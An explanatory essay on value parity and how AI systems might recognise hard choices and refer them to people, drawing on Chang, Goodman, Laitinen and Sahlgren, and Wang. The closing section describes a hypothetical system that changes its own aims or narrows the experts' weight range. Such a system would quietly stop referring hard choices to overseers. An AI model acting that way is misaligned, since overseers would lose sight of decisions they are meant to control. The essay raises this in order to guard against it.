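According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang argued in a February 2025 talk that developers make two false assumptions about values before they write any rules. The first is that something measurable can stand in for a value in a wide range of circumstances. For example, hiring software may look for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current employees, and so mark people down for not belonging to the same groups. The second is the trichotomy thesis.

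*Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2022) gives several reasons why equal steps in what a computer measures may be very unequal steps in value. A person's tenth car adds much less to their life than the first did, and a machine with one part missing may be worthless. A lie can even be good in a game of bluff.

Chang's remedy is to build small, specialised systems that mostly work with evaluative facts instead of proxies. It is unclear how a computer could find out which of two applicants is kinder without a measurable sign, such as a colleague's rating. Laitinen and Sahlgren recommend including people's evaluations in the training data. This may be the best developers can do, but a rating is also a proxy, and a colleague may rate an applicant highly out of friendship.

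Correcting the first mistake would not correct the second, because a careers app might measure everything about law and music perfectly and still rank one above the other when they are on a par. The harm isn't obvious, since neither career is worse. When Cherwell's interviewer raised a similar doubt, Chang compared such software to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career. The career may be good, but the child has lost the chance to decide what sort of person to become.

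The harm is easier to see when many people use the same software. Suppose law and music are on a par for 10,000 users, and an app ranks law first because of a tiny difference in weights. If they all follow the app, they all become lawyers, whereas they would probably have divided between the two if they had decided for themselves. No user has a worse career as a result, but the app has made thousands of lives more alike for no good reason.

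In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang accepts that machines will increasingly make decisions for people, as banks' software already does with mortgages. She proposes that a machine should recognise hard choices and, in a passage that Wang quotes, "halt its processing and await human input". Her research group is trying to build such systems. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes, that uses simplified models. In recruitment, the software would compare applicants by criteria set by people and flag any hard choice. The hiring committee would then decide which values matter most, and its decision would change the software's later comparisons. The group is also developing an app to help people with their own hard choices by discussing the values at stake and asking what they might commit to.

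A machine that followed the advice in Chang's chapter would have to identify why a choice was hard before it could determine whether to ask anyone. Chang allows it to toss a coin when it is uncertain, when the options are incomparable, or when a vague word leaves the answer open, at least as far as the relation between the options is concerned. She forbids this only when the options are on a par. The small-improvement test doesn't identify which of these makes a choice hard, and no other working test for parity exists.

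The simplest solution is to refer every important hard choice to people, whatever makes it hard. They could then investigate, draw a line or commit to an option. This would keep most of the practical benefit of Chang's proposal. But the reason for asking people would be that the decision matters and they are answerable for it, which is true even if parity doesn't exist.

The software must also recognise when people would be torn. *CLASH* (2025) tested language models on high-stakes dilemmas and found them poor at predicting ambivalence. Laitinen and Sahlgren expect parity to be especially difficult to learn because it isn't transitive, so software can't infer one case of parity from two others. They conclude that training data would need labels for pairs of applicants, and 200 applicants make 19,900 pairs. If the software instead compared applicants under several sets of weights, developers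 wouldn't need to label every pair, because the weights determine all the pairs at once. They would still need to find out which weights are reasonable.

Even perfect recognition of hard choices could produce too many questions. If 5% of those pairs were hard, the committee would face about 1,000 of them. It could reduce the number by considering only choices that affect the result. Suppose there are ten interview places, eight applicants clearly deserve one, and five others compete for the last two. The committee then has to discuss only those five, however many hard comparisons there are among the rest.

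Some AI systems have to decide too quickly to ask a person even one question. If a self-driving car compared paths ten times a second and found one comparison in a hundred hard, it would interrupt its passenger every ten seconds. Wang points out that this would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. People have to settle hard choices for such systems beforehand, in this case when they decide how the car should drive.

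### Is parity a hard limit on AI?

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) concludes that AI cannot resolve hard choices and shouldn't try. He argues that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces success to a single number, and that no such number can represent options that are on a par. He also argues that resolving a hard choice requires someone to create a new reason by committing to an option, which only a moral agent can do. He therefore rejects the hope of Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, that solving intelligence would make it possible to solve everything else.

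He also criticises Stuart Russell's plan for machines that learn what people value by watching them choose. If people form some of their preferences only as they choose, no complete set exists for a machine to discover beforehand. This is a good objection to a machine that infers a fixed ranking from a few past choices, but a weaker objection to one that stays uncertain and keeps asking people.

The first part of his argument confuses a measure of how well software does its task with a ranking of the options it judges. Suppose developers train software on 1,000 pairs of applicants that a committee has labelled "first better", "second better", "equal" or "hard". The objective function can count wrong labels. If one version of the software makes 100 mistakes and another makes 80, the second is better at the task. That comparison fits the trichotomy thesis, yet the software can still label two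 applicants "hard". A single objective prevents software from recognising hard choices only if it also ranks the options.

The second part depends on Chang's claim that people can create reasons by willing them. If she is wrong, a machine that picks one of two careers isn't missing anything that a person could add by committing to one. If she is right, the machine can't commit on a person's behalf, but software can still make thousands of decisions that follow from a commitment the person has made. Goodman allows for this in his main example, where people commit to one of several measures of fairness and developers can then build it into an AI system.

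Goodman suspects that research on fair algorithms has had little effect because organisations are reluctant to commit to a definition of fairness. A company that accepts its supplier's default measure has drifted, in Chang's sense. Requiring the company to record its choice and its reasons would let applicants know what to object to, though it would not guarantee a good choice.

According to the Oxford Faculty of Law, Goodman now leads a project on software that would recognise the hard choices senior military commanders face, in war games and in the field, and help each commander deal with them using values. The commander still decides, which is consistent with Goodman's limit. But the people near a target bear most of the consequences, and a commander's personal commitment gives them no reason to accept the result. If the software adapted to each commander, two officers in the same position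 might get different advice about the same village.

### Settling hard choices in advance

When there is no time to ask, designers can decide beforehand which value should take priority. Laitinen and Sahlgren agree with Goodman that robots can't create reasons by committing, but doubt that designers can do it for them. They compare a designer to someone who tries to make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place. A designer who programs a robot always to prefer P to R controls the result, but may have no authority to commit anyone else. The robot will also no longer recognise the choice as hard, and may face a new hard choice between P and R+, a slightly improved version of R.

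A designer can avoid the last of these problems by choosing the rule carefully. The hospital director, who thought printed reasons were worth between two and six extra urgent cases caught per 100, could tell the software to prefer the version with reasons whenever the choice is hard. That version catches 88 cases, so the rule would select it over any rival without reasons that catches fewer than 94. Slightly improving the rival causes no new difficulty until it catches 94, and by then the choice is no longer hard. In effect, the director has valued printed reasons at six cases, the top of her range.

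The rule "When in doubt, choose explanations" always gives explanations the greatest weight that anyone considers reasonable, even though it sounds like a modest way to break ties. A hospital that adopted it should tell patients that it may miss nearly six more urgent cases per 100 in return for explanations. It should also review the rule as it learns more, because a commitment made before the software was in use may look very different after a year of missed cases.

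Users can sometimes settle a hard choice in real time. Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest that a delivery robot could stop and phone its owner. This is reasonable if the robot has to choose between two parcels, but not if it is blocking an ambulance. A robot that often phones also isn't fully autonomous. They also consider a simpler solution, in which the robot treats both options as good enough and tosses a coin.

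### Picking at random or letting the system decide

Wang distinguishes picking an option from resolving a hard choice. Someone who tosses a coin between two careers has picked one, but still has no preference. To resolve the choice, she would have to deliberate until she preferred one, without learning anything new about either. Wang calls an AI agent's inability to do this the Resolution Problem. A system that recognises a hard choice can refer it to a person or pick at random. If the technology existed, it could also resolve the choice itself.

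Random picking is fast, takes little computation and is sometimes fair. A lottery between two patients with equally strong claims to a liver gives each of them a chance, whereas a fixed rule might favour the same kind of patient every time. But repeated picking can waste value, as when someone swaps a $101,000 legal career for a music career, and then swaps the music career for a $100,000 legal career. Software that tossed a coin over each swap would make both swaps a quarter of the time, so it needs to keep a record of the options it has given up.

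Wang also worries about accountability. A coin toss breaks the link between an agent's aims and what it does, so if we ever hold AI systems responsible for their hard choices, we may want them to resolve those choices instead of picking. Wang admits this is a big "if". For now, it seems more important that the people who decide to use a lottery remain responsible for it, since a hospital that allocates livers at random still decides which patients may enter the draw.

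Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI system reconsider its aims as people do. Some systems can modify their own reward functions, but only within a framework that people have designed. Wang also sees reasons not to go further. A system that could change its aims might adopt ones that conflict with ours, and its decisions would be harder to explain. There may also be some trade-offs that people should settle themselves.

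How dangerous this would be depends on how much the system could change. In the liver example, the experts accepted any weight on saving lives from 0.4 to 0.6. A system that could only narrow this range might narrow it to 0.55 to 0.6, and would then rank policy A above policy B. This wouldn't contradict the experts, who had left that choice open, and the system would still rank C above B, as every expert does. A system that could choose any weight might choose 0.1 and rank B above C, which no expert considers reasonable.

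Wang notes that resolving a hard choice requires only this limited kind of change, but that it may be difficult to distinguish from broader changes. Even narrowing the range can hide hard choices from the experts. Once the range is narrowed to weights from 0.55 to 0.6, the choice between A and B no longer counts as hard, so the system stops referring it to them. After many such decisions, the system might refer almost nothing, and the experts could conclude that hard choices had become rare. To prevent this, developers could keep the original range in a separate program that the system can't alter, and have that program report every choice that would have been hard at the start.
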